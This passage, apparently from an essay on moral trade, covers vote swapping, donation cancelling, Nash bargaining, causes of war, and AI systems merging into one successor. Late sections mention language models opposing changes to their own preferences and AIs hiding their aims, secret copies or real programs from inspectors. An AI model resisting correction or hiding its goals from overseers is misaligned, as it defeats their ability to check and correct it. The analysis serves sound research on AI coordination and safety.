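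These swaps are easier to arrange than the deal between Rebecca and Christopher, because the partners are close to being allies. Both want Trump to lose, even though they prefer different winners. Trump's supporters had no part in the swaps, and if the swaps had succeeded, his supporters would have had to live under a president they had voted against.

### Did the swaps change anyone's vote?

A Clinton supporter who arranges a swap can't see the partner's ballot. The partner might have voted for Clinton without any deal, which is the problem of counterfactual trust again. Coppock (2018), in *A Field Experimental Test of Vote Swapping*, expected this second problem to be severe. He reasoned that anyone who dislikes Trump enough to look for a swap will probably vote for Clinton whether or not a stranger in a safe state votes for a third party.

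He tested this during the 2016 campaign with the website TrumpTraders.org. Of 4,500 supporters of third-party candidates who had signed up in swing states, he chose 500 at random and had the site leave them unmatched, as if no partner was available. The site tried to match the rest as usual and put successful pairs in touch on Facebook. After the election, 25 per cent of the unmatched group said they had voted for Clinton, compared with 57 per cent of the other group. So about a quarter of these voters would have supported Clinton anyway, and the offer of a swap seems to have changed the votes of about another third.

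This is the best evidence there is that a moral trade between strangers can work, but it is fragile. Only 218 people answered the survey. At the response rate Coppock reports, roughly 25 of them were in the unmatched group, and he relied on respondents' own reports of how they voted. He also estimates that a completed swap could have raised the chance of a Clinton vote by as much as 86.5 percentage points, by dividing the 32-point difference by the 37 per cent of the matched group who said they had swapped. But 15 per cent of the unmatched group also said they had swapped. If we take those answers at face value and divide by the 22-point difference in swap rates instead, we get about 145 points, which is impossible, so the data can't support so precise an estimate.

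Only 54 per cent of Coppock's respondents thought that people on such sites could be trusted to keep their word. Some said they doubted their own partner but considered the swap worth trying. They had little to lose, because a Clinton supporter in California who keeps a promise to a cheat wastes only a vote that was very unlikely to affect the result. But if Christopher cheated Rebecca, the gun control campaign would get his $1,000 and her campaign would get nothing from her to offset it.

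### Who would refuse to cancel a donation

Nobody has run a comparable experiment with real donations. The closest are Pelc's surveys, in which large majorities accepted a deal like Rebecca and Christopher's. In the first survey, respondents could choose between a children's hospital, an animal shelter and a conservation group. American opinion data show little connection between these causes and party. So many people accepted that Pelc tried to make the offer in the second survey less attractive, for example by sending the money to public parks, which he thought few people would feel strongly about. He also described the other party to the deal as either a moderate or a strongly committed opponent.

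In this second survey, 88 per cent of moderate partisans accepted, compared with 78 per cent of strong ones. Pelc had predicted this, on the ground that people with strong views give up more when they withhold a donation. His own mathematical model suggests a different reason. Suppose a Democrat and a Republican have $100 each. If the Democrat gives *D* dollars to the Democrats, the Republican gives *R* dollars to the Republicans, and the rest goes to parks, the model gives the Democrat's utility as

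*U* = *γ*(*D* − *R*) + *α*(200 − *D* − *R*)

Here *γ* is how much a dollar for either party matters to the Democrat, and *α* is the value of a dollar for parks. Without a deal, *D* and *R* are both 100 and the utility is 0. If both keep the deal, *D* and *R* are both 0 and the utility is 200*α*. Since *γ* drops out of both results, a strong partisan gains just as much as a moderate from a deal that both sides keep, and strength of feeling matters only if someone cheats. The table gives the results for invented values, with *α* at 0.5 and *γ* at 1 for a moderate and 2 for a strong partisan.

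| What happens | Moderate | Strong partisan |
|---|---|---|
| No deal | 0 | 0 |
| Both keep the deal | +100 | +100 |
| Only the other side cheats | −50 | −150 |
| Only this person cheats | +150 | +250 |

A moderate who intends to keep the deal should accept it if there is more than a one-in-three chance that the other side will keep it too. A strong partisan should accept only if that chance is above 60 per cent. This fits Pelc's observation that people with strong views worried especially about whether the other side would keep its word. It may also help explain why respondents were no more willing to deal with a committed opponent than with a moderate one (83 and 82 per cent accepted). A committed opponent has more to withdraw from the fight, but is also more tempted to cheat.

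The people most likely to refuse are therefore also the most likely to be donors. Atheists were more willing to trade than believers in the second survey, and believers were less willing the more important religion was to them. Pelc's introduction says conservatives were less open to such deals, but his first survey found no link with left-right politics.

The table lists the reservations of people in Pelc's first survey, including those who accepted the deal. The percentages are of the 1,122 people who considered each kind of donation.

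| Main reservation | Parties | Abortion |
|---|---|---|
| The other person might not keep the deal | 27 | 23 |
| People should not make deals over moral or political beliefs | 14 | 17 |
| My side's organisations are more effective | 12 | 14 |
| I would be betraying my beliefs | 4 | 12 |
| None of these | 43 | 34 |

On abortion, the two objections of principle add up to 29 per cent, which is more than the 23 per cent who chose distrust.

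Psychologists have studied this kind of reluctance in research on sacred values, which people are unwilling to trade for ordinary goods such as money. Pelc cites experiments by Philip Tetlock and colleagues in which people reaffirmed a sacred value when it was threatened. He suspects that reading about vote trading in Congress put his own respondents off for a similar reason, but allows that they may just disapprove of what legislators do and let that disapproval affect their own decision. Ord suggests in a footnote that a special currency, good only for buying moral services, might make people more comfortable with trading. Rebecca and Christopher have little need for such a currency, since all their money goes to causes they believe in.

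### Why such trades are rare

Legal obstacles clearly stopped some of these trades, closing websites in 2000 and leaving Repledge without an answer in 2012. But the 2007 ruling did not lead to large-scale vote swapping, and Repledge did not get started after it was approved in 2015. Legal trouble can explain why particular projects failed, but not why there are still so few.

There is better evidence that distrust is an obstacle, although thousands of people have swapped votes with strangers they could not check on, because they had little to lose if they were cheated. Distrust is a more serious obstacle to private deals over donations. A service like Repledge would remove most of it, but each side would still be unsure what the other would have given anyway.

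Disagreement about exchange rates seems to be a smaller problem. Swap Your Vote offered two protest votes for one because swing-state activists had told the organisers how much they were asking of people, and both sides traded on those terms. Ord's arithmetic also shows that cancelling donations dollar for dollar makes sense under a wide range of beliefs. Some people are uncomfortable bargaining over moral commitments. This discomfort is common on abortion, but even there nearly three-quarters of Pelc's respondents accepted the deal.

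Another possibility is that people donate partly to show which side they are on. American campaigns have to try to report the names of people who give them more than $200, and a gift redirected to a hospital would not appear on that list. Pelc's respondents had no one to impress, so his surveys can't measure how much this matters. Vote swappers are also poor evidence, because they vote in secret. Still, if Coppock's result holds, many people who wanted to register a protest were content to have a stranger do it for them.

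The time and money needed to organise such trades probably explain their rarity better than any of these. Swap Your Vote started only about two weeks before the election, and an activist in Arizona told Votebeat that many of the friends he contacted had already voted. Repledge could not raise $2 million. Moral trades are much more common among organisations that can afford lawyers and permanent staff. In 1987 the charity Conservation International bought $650,000 of Bolivia's debt at a discount, in return for protected areas in the Amazon. Pelc, who counts this as a moral trade, says more than 140 such swaps have followed. He also includes trade agreements in which rich countries offer access to their markets in return for better labour or environmental standards, though critics suspect these clauses mainly protect domestic industries.

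It is hard to see who would pay to organise the cancelling of donations between individuals. Political parties know who their donors are and could easily tell them about a service like Repledge. But Pelc notes that parties use the other side's fundraising to raise more money themselves, and every cancelled donation would leave them with less.

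## Two movements bargain instead of fighting for control

Rebecca and Christopher risked only $1,000 each. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Brian Tomasik imagines a dispute in which the loser gets nothing. Deep ecologists want to preserve the Earth's ecosystems as they are, including the suffering of wild animals. Animal welfarists want to reduce that suffering drastically, even if this means eliminating most wildlife habitats. The two movements are racing to control the first artificial general intelligence, a machine about as capable as humans across nearly all kinds of work, and the winner can impose its values on the whole future.

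Each side scores winning as 100 and losing as 0. If they are equally strong, fighting gives each an expected score of 50. But the ecologists may value the variety of species more than numbers, and large, majestic animals more than termites and cockroaches. Some might even accept robot animals, or simulations that leave out the suffering. The welfarists could therefore offer to remove 60 per cent of suffering wild animals, starting with those the ecologists would miss least, and to keep some of every kind. Tomasik supposes that the ecologists might rate this deal 60 per cent as good as complete victory. Each side would then have a certain 60 instead of an even chance of 100 or 0.

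### Curved and straight frontiers

The best available deals form what economists call a frontier, a line along which neither side can gain unless the other loses. For illustration, Tomasik uses the formula

*D* = 100 − *A*²/100

where *A* is the welfarists' score and *D* is the ecologists'. We can read *A* as the percentage of wild suffering that the welfarists remove. Removing the first 10 per cent costs the ecologists only 1 point, because the welfarists start with the insects. Going from 50 to 60 per cent costs them 11 points, and the last 10 per cent, which takes the animals they love most, costs 19. A deal that gives the welfarists 50 leaves the ecologists with 75, whereas an even race gives both an expected score of 50.

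If the frontier were the straight line *D* = 100 − *A*, the ecologists would lose one point for every point the welfarists gained. Each side already expects 50 points from the race, so 50 each would be the only deal that neither would refuse. Tomasik's example of a straight frontier is a contest between one agent that wants only paperclips and another that wants only staples. If the paperclip-maker has a two-thirds chance of winning, both are indifferent between racing and dividing the material two to one.

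Now suppose someone designs a staple with room for paperclips inside it. The staple-maker can offer to fill its staples with paperclips in return for more than a third of the material, and both sides can get more of what they want. The gain in Tomasik's cases, as in Victoria and Paul's deal, comes from differences like these, which let one side give the other something valuable while giving up little itself.

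### The Nash bargaining solution

In the even race, both sides would do better than racing under any deal that gives the welfarists between 50 and about 71. They agree that they should make a deal but disagree about which one. The mathematician John Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, proposed a rule for choosing. He set out four conditions:

- The parties should not settle on a deal if another would be better for both.
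- If their positions are exactly alike, they should gain equally.
- The choice should not depend on the scale on which either party measures its utility.
- If an option that they would not have chosen disappears, their choice should stay the same.

Nash proved that the only rule meeting all four conditions is to choose the deal that maximises the product of the parties' gains over the no-deal outcome. Maximising the sum of the gains would break the third condition, because a party could shift the result in its favour by multiplying all its numbers by ten. Under Nash's rule, this would multiply every product by ten, so the same deal would still have the largest product.

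Suppose the ecologists are much stronger, with an 80 per cent chance of winning against the welfarists' 20. The no-deal outcome is then 20 for the welfarists and 80 for the ecologists. The welfarists' gain from a deal is *A* − 20, and the ecologists' gain is *D* − 80, which on Tomasik's frontier equals 20 − *A*²/100. The product of the gains is

*P* = (*A* − 20)(20 − *A*²/100)

To find its peak, we set the derivative with respect to *A* to zero:

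20 − *A*²/100 − (*A* − 20)*A*/50 = 0

Multiplying by −100 and collecting terms gives

3*A*² − 40*A* − 2000 = 0

The positive solution is *A* = 33.3, which makes *D* = 88.9. Tomasik calculates the product only at every second point and puts the peak at around 34 and 88. At the exact solution, one more point for the welfarists would mean two-thirds of a point less for the ecologists, whose gain of 8.9 is also two-thirds of the welfarists' gain of 13.3. A small move in either direction would therefore raise one side's gain by the same percentage as it lowered the other's, and a larger move would reduce the product.

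The same calculation for other odds gives the results below, with the welfarists' score first.

| Welfarists' chance of winning | No deal | Nash solution | Gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20, 80 | 33.3, 88.9 | +13.3, +8.9 |
| 50% | 50, 50 | 60.8, 63.1 | +10.8, +13.1 |
| 80% | 80, 20 | 84.8, 28.1 | +4.8, +8.1 |

Real negotiators make offers and counter-offers instead of multiplying gains. But Bishop (1964), in *A Zeuthen-Hicks Theory of Bargaining*, reports that John Harsanyi showed that an older theory of how negotiators give ground, by the Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen, implies Nash's outcome. Suppose the welfarists propose a deal worth 40 to them and 84 to the ecologists, and the ecologists propose one worth 30 and 91. The welfarists would lose 10 by giving in and 20 if the talks collapsed, so they should hold out only if they think the risk of collapse is below 50 per cent. The ecologists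 would lose 7 by giving in and 11 in a collapse, so they can hold out at any risk up to 64 per cent. The welfarists can bear less risk, so they make the next concession. If the two sides keep conceding in small steps this way, they meet at the Nash solution.

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, replaced some of Nash's conditions with other reasonable ones and derived a solution in which each party gets the same fraction of the most it could have hoped to gain. With odds of 20 to 80, this gives the welfarists 33.5 and the ecologists 88.8, so the choice of rule hardly matters in this case. It could matter more if the frontier had a different shape.

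Neither side has to follow any of these rules. If the welfarists insisted on 40 and the ecologists believed them, the ecologists would do better to accept 84 than to race for an expected 80. Tomasik notes that every deal on this stretch of the frontier is stable in this sense, since neither side can do better by changing only its own demand. With more than two factions, some could also break away and make a separate deal. Nash's rule is best understood as a proposal that both sides could recognise as principled, and they may need one to reach a deal before the race is over.

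### What the stronger side can demand

The terms in the table closely follow each side's odds of winning. The welfarists get 33 when they are weak and 85 when they are strong, although their moral arguments are equally good in both cases. Tomasik observes that most people think everyone deserves an equal say, but that in a compromise of this kind "those with more power get more of what they want", and he sees no way to avoid this. A party with no chance of winning could not demand anything. Wild animals are in that position, so their suffering affects the terms only because the welfarists care about it.

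The relevant odds are each movement's chances of winning the whole contest, which may differ a good deal from its present strength. Tomasik thinks that the movement to reduce wild-animal suffering is small but could grow significantly, so he would not settle early for minor concessions. He compares the movement to a start-up deciding whether to sell. Holding out can lose money, however. Groupon turned down $5.75 billion from Google in 2010, and within two years the stock market valued it at less than that.

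Some of a party's bargaining power comes from sources other than its odds of winning. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, uses a version of Nash's rule that gives extra weight to the gain of whichever side is more patient, acts faster or is better able to commit itself. If the two movements had even odds and the ecologists' gain had four times the weight of the welfarists', the deal would move from about 61 for the welfarists and 63 for the ecologists to about 55 and 70.

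Mohseni also compares the no-deal outcome with a no-interaction baseline, which is what a party would have had if the other did not exist. Bargaining guarantees only that a party does no worse than the no-deal outcome, which can be well below the baseline, as it was in the paperclip-lovers' feud with their neighbours.

Toleration in Tomasik's case might mean dividing the world's wilderness in half and letting each movement manage its own part. If the value of wilderness to each movement is proportional to its area, each would score 50. Two equally strong movements would both do better under the Nash solution, because they could decide species by species instead of dividing the land. Welfarists with only a 20 per cent chance of winning would get 33 from the bargain, so they should prefer the equal split. The ecologists would refuse it, since they expect 80 from racing for control, and they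 could reply that nobody had promised the welfarists half. The wilderness belonged to neither side, like the unclaimed galaxies in Carlsmith's story.

### Agents who would rather gamble

So far, each side has compared a guaranteed score with an average of possible scores. The division of land, matter or money that those scores imply depends on how quickly each side's utility rises as it gets more.

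Tomasik describes an agent that wants to build a happy brain and thinks the brain's value grows with the square of its size. If *M* is all the matter within reach, winning everything is worth *M*². An even chance of winning is worth *M*²/2, while a guaranteed half of the matter is worth only (*M*/2)², or *M*²/4, so the agent would rather race than share. If two such agents faced each other, an equal division would give each a score of 25 out of 100, and the frontier would curve inwards instead of outwards. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare, but advises caution about the possibility.

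He goes too far in presenting them as agents for whom compromise is not beneficial. They have no use for dividing the total, but if the race uses up any resources, they would both do better to toss a coin for the whole amount. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) makes this point about risk-seeking states. A fight is a lottery that uses up the players' resources, and both would prefer a lottery with the same odds that used none, provided the loser accepted the result.

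Most people have the opposite attitude. Tomasik's example is an egoist who wants one immortal copy of herself and has little use for a second galaxy. A tiny guaranteed share gives her nearly everything she wants, whereas a race would probably leave her with nothing. She gains from a deal as a householder gains from fire insurance. Both sides can gain even if only one is cautious, just as an insurer that can easily absorb the loss of a single house still benefits from the policy along with its customer.

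Caution also weakens a bargainer. Tomasik's frontier is exactly what results if two parties divide a single resource, and one party's score rises with the square root of its share while the other's rises in direct proportion. If the first, more cautious party has a 20 per cent chance of winning the race for control, the Nash solution gives it only 11 per cent of the resource, so it gives up almost half of the share it could expect on average from racing. It still prefers the deal because, on a scale where the whole resource is worth 100 to it, a certain 11 per cent is worth 33 and the race is worth only 20.

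### Why fights happen when a deal exists

If both sides can gain from compromise, it is odd that anyone fights. Tomasik wonders why two evenly matched bull seals don't divide a harem of 100 cows and avoid injury. The political scientist James Fearon asked the same question about states in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War is always wasteful in hindsight, since both sides would have been better off reaching the same settlement without fighting.

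In Fearon's example, two parties can divide $100 by agreement, or each can pay $20 to fight for all of it with an even chance of winning. Fighting gives each an average of $30, so if both are indifferent to risk, both prefer any division that gives each of them more than $30. In general, if one side would win with probability *p*, and fighting would cost the two sides *c*₁ and *c*₂ as fractions of the prize, both prefer any deal that gives the first side a share between *p* − *c*₁ and *p* + *c*₂. Fearon's parties want the same money, so their frontier is straight and they gain only by avoiding the cost of the fight, whereas Tomasik's race costs nothing and all the gain comes from the curve of the frontier. A real contest would usually offer both kinds of gain, which makes fighting even harder to explain.

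Fearon's first explanation is private information and a reason to lie about it. If each side in the $100 dispute is sure it would win, each values fighting at $80, and no division can satisfy both. In Tomasik's even race, the curved frontier allows some overconfidence, because one deal can give each side up to about 62. If each believes its chance of winning is above 62 per cent, they will race. They could correct the mistake by comparing what they know, but a side that admits weakness gets worse terms, so neither has much reason to believe the other.

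The war between Russia and Japan in 1904 illustrates the problem. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, and refused to make real concessions over Korea and Manchuria. The Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances of winning at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence about both armies, but the Russians would not have believed its boasts, and it could not prove them without giving away its plan of attack. A state can make a warning more believable by mobilising troops or staking its leaders' reputation, but Fearon points out that such signals convince people partly because they make war more likely.

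The second explanation is that the parties can't commit to keeping a deal. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel. But each would most like to shoot the other in the back, and there is no sheriff to stop him. Similarly, a side that is getting stronger can offer generous terms today but can't credibly promise to honour them once it no longer has to. According to Fearon, a declining state may therefore attack even if it expects no invasion, because it fears the peace it will have to accept later.

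Powell worked out how large a shift in power has to be to cause war. Suppose two states divide 100 units of wealth every year, and a war would destroy 20 per cent of all future wealth and give the winner the rest. The rising state's chance of victory is 30 per cent now and will soon be 70 per cent. If the declining state fights now, it can expect 70 per cent of 80, or 56 units a year. If it waits, it will have to concede 56 units a year to its stronger rival and keep only 44. A far-sighted declining state will therefore fight. If the rival's chance were going to rise only to 50 per cent, the declining state would choose peace, because it would concede 40 and keep 60. In Powell's model, war comes when power shifts quickly and by more than the parties save by not fighting.

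This is a problem for Tomasik's advice to hold out while one's movement grows. Suppose the ecologists have an 80 per cent chance of winning today but expect it to fall to 20 per cent. A bargain now would get them 88.9, provided the welfarists keep to its terms after becoming stronger. If the welfarists then insisted on a new bargain, the ecologists would get 28.1. Unless the ecologists can bind the welfarists to the original terms, they do better to force the contest now, with an expected 80.

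Fearon's third explanation is that some prizes can't be divided, and he mentions abortion and the choice of a prince for the Spanish throne. He finds this less convincing than his other explanations, because rivals can usually add a payment, take turns or draw lots. Some Mafia bosses have used lotteries to divide building contracts between families. Powell goes further and treats indivisibility as a commitment problem. If two states drew lots for a holy city, with the same odds as in a war, both would do better than by fighting. But nothing would stop the loser from using its army afterward. Victoria and Paul's coin toss had the same problem, though the loser could do nothing worse than go home.

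Private information has probably received too much attention as an explanation for war. Powell points out that Britain went to war with Germany in 1939 after it had become more certain of what Hitler wanted and learned that it would rather fight him than satisfy him. Fearon later observed that after a few years of civil war, both sides usually understand each other's strength quite well, yet many civil wars last much longer.

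### What very capable agents could avoid

Many of these obstacles look like human limitations. *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) examines which obstacles would remain for artificial agents that are good at proving what they know and at making binding commitments. Such an agent might let a rival inspect a copy of it, or the two might build a common successor to carry out their treaty.

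*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton) studies agents that can reveal a secret on condition that the other side commits to a particular agreement. With such an arrangement, Japan could have shown Russia its true strength in 1904, and Russia would have bound itself in return to accept terms based on the real odds and not to exploit what it learned about Japanese plans. Agents with these powers could also hold a binding lottery for a prize they can't divide, so indivisible stakes would give them no reason to fight. They would always have some peaceful solution to the problems of secrecy and broken promises.

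They may not have these powers when they need them. In joint work with DiGiovanni, Clifton and Martin warn that early systems might be able to start a destructive conflict before they can inspect each other or redesign themselves. Even if they could make themselves more transparent, doing so might take too long in a race. The inner workings of a very complex agent might also be impractical to check. And the parties in Tomasik's race are human movements, which would have to agree before the first such machine exists and then trust the winner to honour the agreement when nobody could force it to.

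Rapid shifts in power are likely to be the hardest problem during this period. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's two main explanations for war to states competing to build superintelligence, and concludes that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of pre-emptive war. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) reverses Fearon's usual signalling problem, in which a state tries to convince a rival that it would fight. A state about to gain a decisive advantage has to convince its rival that it would not abuse that advantage, but a state that secretly intended to do so would give the same assurances. Mohseni adds that any device for holding a growing AI system to its promises has to work even if the system later becomes able to outthink whoever enforces them.

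Greater intelligence alone won't remove these obstacles. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) argues that bargaining fails because of the parties' incentives, so more capable systems may fail in the same way. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein expects information to be a particular problem between humans and AI systems, because people find it hard to measure what the systems can do. He also limits the bargaining model to parties of roughly comparable power, since people who step on an anthill lose almost nothing in the conflict and have no reason to negotiate.

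Even agents that could prove everything and keep every promise could still end up in conflict if they committed to incompatible demands. Suppose the welfarists commit to accepting nothing below 70, hoping the ecologists will give way, and the ecologists simultaneously do the same. On Tomasik's frontier, a deal that gives the welfarists 70 leaves the ecologists with 51, so no deal can satisfy both, and the two sides will race for an expected 50 each. Clifton and colleagues suggest that agents could attach a fallback to each commitment, such as a second round of bargaining if the first demands are incompatible. But both sides would have to adopt the fallback before knowing the other's demand, and an agent that is very good at binding itself can also lock in a bad demand more quickly.

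## Two artificial minds replace themselves with one successor

Two agents that have signed a binding treaty still have to watch each other, argue about what the treaty means and bargain again over anything it doesn't cover. In *trade or merge?*, Wei Dai (2008) suggested that artificial minds could avoid most of this work by becoming a single mind.

Dai's message, posted to a mailing list, begins with two companies that want to work together. If they trade, they have to pay for bargaining and for enforcing contracts, and they miss opportunities because each knows things the other doesn't. If they merge, they avoid some of these costs but add to their agency costs, the losses that arise when the people who run a firm serve their own interests instead of its owners'. These losses continue for as long as the merged firm exists.

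Two AIs might avoid both kinds of cost by building a third AI that tries to maximise a weighted average of their utility functions, and transferring all their information and physical assets to it. They would need to verify only once, during construction, that the new AI will pursue the agreed aim. Dai thought this would be much easier than proving what program an existing AI is running. If so, any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a singleton, a single agent with nobody left to bargain with.

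Minds that can't merge but can modify themselves could all adopt the same combined utility function, perhaps with a trusted third party to check that each had done so. Dai noticed that this process might stop when only two groups were left, since there would be no third party.

Relying on a single check is also the plan's weakness. A trader who catches a partner cheating in the tenth year can stop trading, but two AIs that made a mistake in building their successor would no longer exist to correct it.

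### Paperclips and thumbtacks

Suppose humans build an AI that wants only to turn the universe into paperclips, and aliens in the Andromeda galaxy build one that wants only thumbtacks. If they fight when they meet, one of them will lose everything. The winner will have spent resources on weapons and may be too weak to resist a third power, and the loser may destroy whatever it can before it is defeated. But both are excellent forecasters. If they agree that the paperclip AI has a 60 per cent chance of winning, they could replace themselves with one AI that makes paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix. Writers on AI call this a values handshake.

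An agent can advance its aim by replacing itself with a successor that only partly shares it. Suppose there are 100 units of matter, each enough for one paperclip or one thumbtack, and a war would destroy 20 of them. With a 60 per cent chance of winning the remaining 80 units, the paperclip AI can expect 48 paperclips from fighting. A successor with mixed aims would make 60. The paperclip AI judges its options only by the number of paperclips, so it prefers the successor, even though the successor also values thumbtacks.

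Normally such an agent has good reason to protect its aim, because a version of itself that wanted something else would make fewer paperclips. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) found a hint of this attitude in language models. Larger models were more opposed to futures in which their own strong preferences had changed. A merger differs from an ordinary change of aim because the other AI changes too and contributes its resources. An agent that also valued its own survival would lose something by merging, and would presumably ask for better terms.

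The two AIs could also avoid war by dividing the universe 60–40 and leaving each other alone. This would be toleration, since each would let the other make objects it considers worthless. To see what merging could add, suppose the universe has two regions, X and Y, each with one unit of matter. The matter in X can be made into three paperclips or one thumbtack, and the matter in Y into one paperclip or three thumbtacks. If the AIs divide each region 60–40, the paperclip AI makes 0.6 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.4 paperclips, and the thumbtack AI makes 0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.6 thumbtacks.

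| | Paperclips | Thumbtacks |
|---|---|---|
| Each region divided 60–40 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Each region divided equally | 2 | 2 |
| Merged agent specialises | 3 | 3 |

A merged agent would use all of X for paperclips and all of Y for thumbtacks. Compared with the 60–40 division, this would produce a quarter more of what the stronger AI wants and nearly twice as much of what the weaker one wants. Nash's bargaining rule would give the same result if the 60–40 division were the no-deal outcome.

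The AIs could reach the same outcome by trading, however. The paperclip AI would only have to give its part of Y in exchange for the thumbtack AI's part of X. For a single swap of territory, merging saves little more than the effort of negotiating. Merging is more useful if circumstances keep changing. Suppose the paperclip AI later discovers a third region that is ideal for thumbtacks. As a trader, it would have to decide how much to reveal before agreeing on terms, and its partner would wonder what it was leaving out. A merged agent would simply start making thumbtacks there. It would also deal with any third power as a single agent, which is good for the two that merged but may be very bad for the third.

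### Sum, product or coin toss

The successor needs a precise aim, and the most obvious one is Dai's weighted average. If the weights are the odds of victory, it will maximise 0.6 × paperclips + 0.4 × thumbtacks. This works in the two regions. Matter in X is worth 1.8 as paperclips and 0.4 as thumbtacks, and matter in Y is worth 0.6 as paperclips and 1.2 as thumbtacks, so the successor makes paperclips in X and thumbtacks in Y.

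The merger works out badly for the thumbtack AI if every unit of matter can make either one paperclip or one thumbtack. The successor gets 0.6 units of utility for each paperclip and 0.4 for each thumbtack, so it makes only paperclips. The thumbtack AI has given up a 40 per cent chance of winning a war and gets no thumbtacks in return.

A weighted product avoids this. The successor would maximise

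paperclips^0.6 × thumbtacks^0.4

which is zero if it makes only one of the two. The table compares the two rules for 100 units of uniform matter.

| Paperclips, thumbtacks | Weighted sum | Weighted product |
|---|---|---|
| 100, 0 | 60 | 0 |
| 80, 20 | 56 | 45.9 |
| 60, 40 | 52 | 51.0 |
| 40, 60 | 48 | 47.0 |
| 0, 100 | 40 | 0 |

Let *p* be the share of matter that goes into paperclips. The product peaks where its logarithm does, and setting the logarithm's derivative to zero gives 0.6/*p* = 0.4/(1 − *p*), so *p* = 0.6. Maximizing the product also gives 3 paperclips and 3 thumbtacks in the two regions. The product is the weighted version of Nash's rule that Mohseni uses, with gains measured from zero.

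The odds of victory are the wrong weights for a sum because they measure how much each side can demand. The weights in a sum decide how many thumbtacks the successor will give up for one more paperclip, which is a different matter. Tomasik's deep ecologists and animal welfarists show the difference. When the welfarists had a 20 per cent chance of winning, the Nash solution gave them 33.3 and the ecologists 88.9. A merged agent that used weights of 0.2 and 0.8 would choose 12.5 for the welfarists and 98.4 for the ecologists, and the welfarists would refuse because they could expect 20 from the race. To arrive at the Nash solution, the weights would have to be 0.4 and 0.6. (They would change again if either side measured its utility on a different scale.)

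With uniform matter, no choice of weights gives a 60–40 mix a higher weighted sum than every other mix. Equal weights make the successor indifferent among all possible mixes, so its designers could tell it to make 60 paperclips and 40 thumbtacks. But if paperclips later became slightly easier to make, the successor would stop making thumbtacks altogether.

Maximizing the product also has a fault, because it can make the successor refuse a gamble that both original AIs would want to take. Suppose a risky new process has an even chance of making either 130 paperclips and no thumbtacks or 90 thumbtacks and no paperclips. On average it would make 65 paperclips and 45 thumbtacks, more of both than the safe mix. Both original AIs would want to take the gamble, since they care only about average output. The successor would turn it down because the product is zero under either outcome.

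The two AIs could also use a lottery. Their successor would take over all their resources and choose at random, with 60–40 odds, whether to pursue only paperclips or only thumbtacks. Each AI can expect as much from this as from the 60–40 mix. Unlike the loser of Victoria and Paul's coin toss, the losing AI couldn't back out, because it would already have handed over everything it owned.

For some goals, a lottery is the only peaceful arrangement worth having. *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (Dai 2008) describes a paperclip AI and a staple AI. Each scores 1 if at least 60 per cent of the accessible universe is turned into its favourite object, and 0 otherwise. If they tolerate each other and take half each, both score 0. A successor that added up their scores would pursue whichever goal was even slightly more likely to succeed, so the AI with the other goal would refuse to merge.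 Both would agree to merge only if each goal had close to an even chance, which a lottery could provide.

Standard decision theory doesn't allow an agent to rank a coin toss between two results above both results. Dai therefore concluded that two rational AIs might be able to merge only into an irrational one. But the successor doesn't have to prefer coin tosses if its builders make it toss one coin at the start and behave like an ordinary maximiser afterwards. Dai's other example, in which the two AIs disagree about the facts, is harder to resolve.

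### Building the successor

In outline, a joint construction has four steps:

1. The two AIs bargain over the successor's design.
2. They build it in a place that both can monitor, and each checks that it runs the agreed program.
3. They transfer their resources to it.
4. They shut down.

During the bargaining, either side could exaggerate its strength, drag out the talks while it grew stronger, or lie about what it wants. The thumbtack AI might claim that anything below 55 thumbtacks is worthless to it, hoping to get more than 40. If it expected an inspection, it could rewrite itself to make the claim true.

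The other side might therefore insist on basing the merger on the aims each AI had before the talks began, and work these out from records of how its makers built and trained it. This would be difficult, because the AI under investigation may be as intelligent as the investigator and can use all that intelligence to hide what it wants.

During construction, one side might hide a flaw in the successor's chips or program. No general method can determine what every possible program will do, but the two AIs need to understand only one, which they can write to be easy to check. Dai's belief that checking the successor is easier than inspecting an existing AI therefore seems reasonable, especially since an existing AI can show its rival a harmless program while running another.

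Each AI may be reluctant to transfer its resources first, in case the other does not follow. The two AIs could solve this by programming the successor to carry out the compromise only if both hand over their resources. If only the paperclip AI does so, the successor acts exactly as the paperclip AI would have, and likewise for the thumbtack AI. Neither AI then loses anything by going first.

This protects against a partner that hands over nothing, but much less well against one that keeps back a small share. The thumbtack AI could transfer 95 per cent of its factories and hide a copy of itself with the rest, and the successor might never find out. Transferring resources in small instalments would limit what either side could lose at each stage, but it wouldn't reveal a hidden reserve. Some assets, such as privileges granted by a third party, may also be impossible to transfer in instalments.

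The technology for a safe merger would also make trade safer. An AI could prove what program it runs by letting its rival supervise while it was rebuilt from scratch. Two AIs that had both done this could read each other's programs and know which promises the other would keep. They could cooperate even in a one-off choice like the one between the paperclip-lovers and their neighbours, if each program cooperates when it can prove that the other will. Dai compares merging with trade between agents that can't read each other's programs, but agents able to merge safely wouldn't be limited to that kind of trade. Merging would still save them the messages that two distant minds have to exchange.

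*How could AIs see each other's source code* discusses why two AIs would need a joint agent when they could carry out the agreed actions themselves. One reply is that neither trusts the other to keep its promises in its own part of space. The reply cites the United Nations as a human precedent, because states give it resources and monitor it closely. But the member states kept their armies and have never stopped monitoring it, so the United Nations is closer to Dai's two companies than to a pair of AIs that hand over everything and shut down.

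### Minds without a utility function

*Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* predicts that AIs will coordinate more easily and on a larger scale than humans, for example by combining their utility functions. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well* objects that they may not have explicit utility functions to combine. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers set during training, and the system's goals are not written out anywhere in those numbers. Two such systems trying to coordinate by reading each other's code would be like two people trying to do so by looking at each other's MRI scans.

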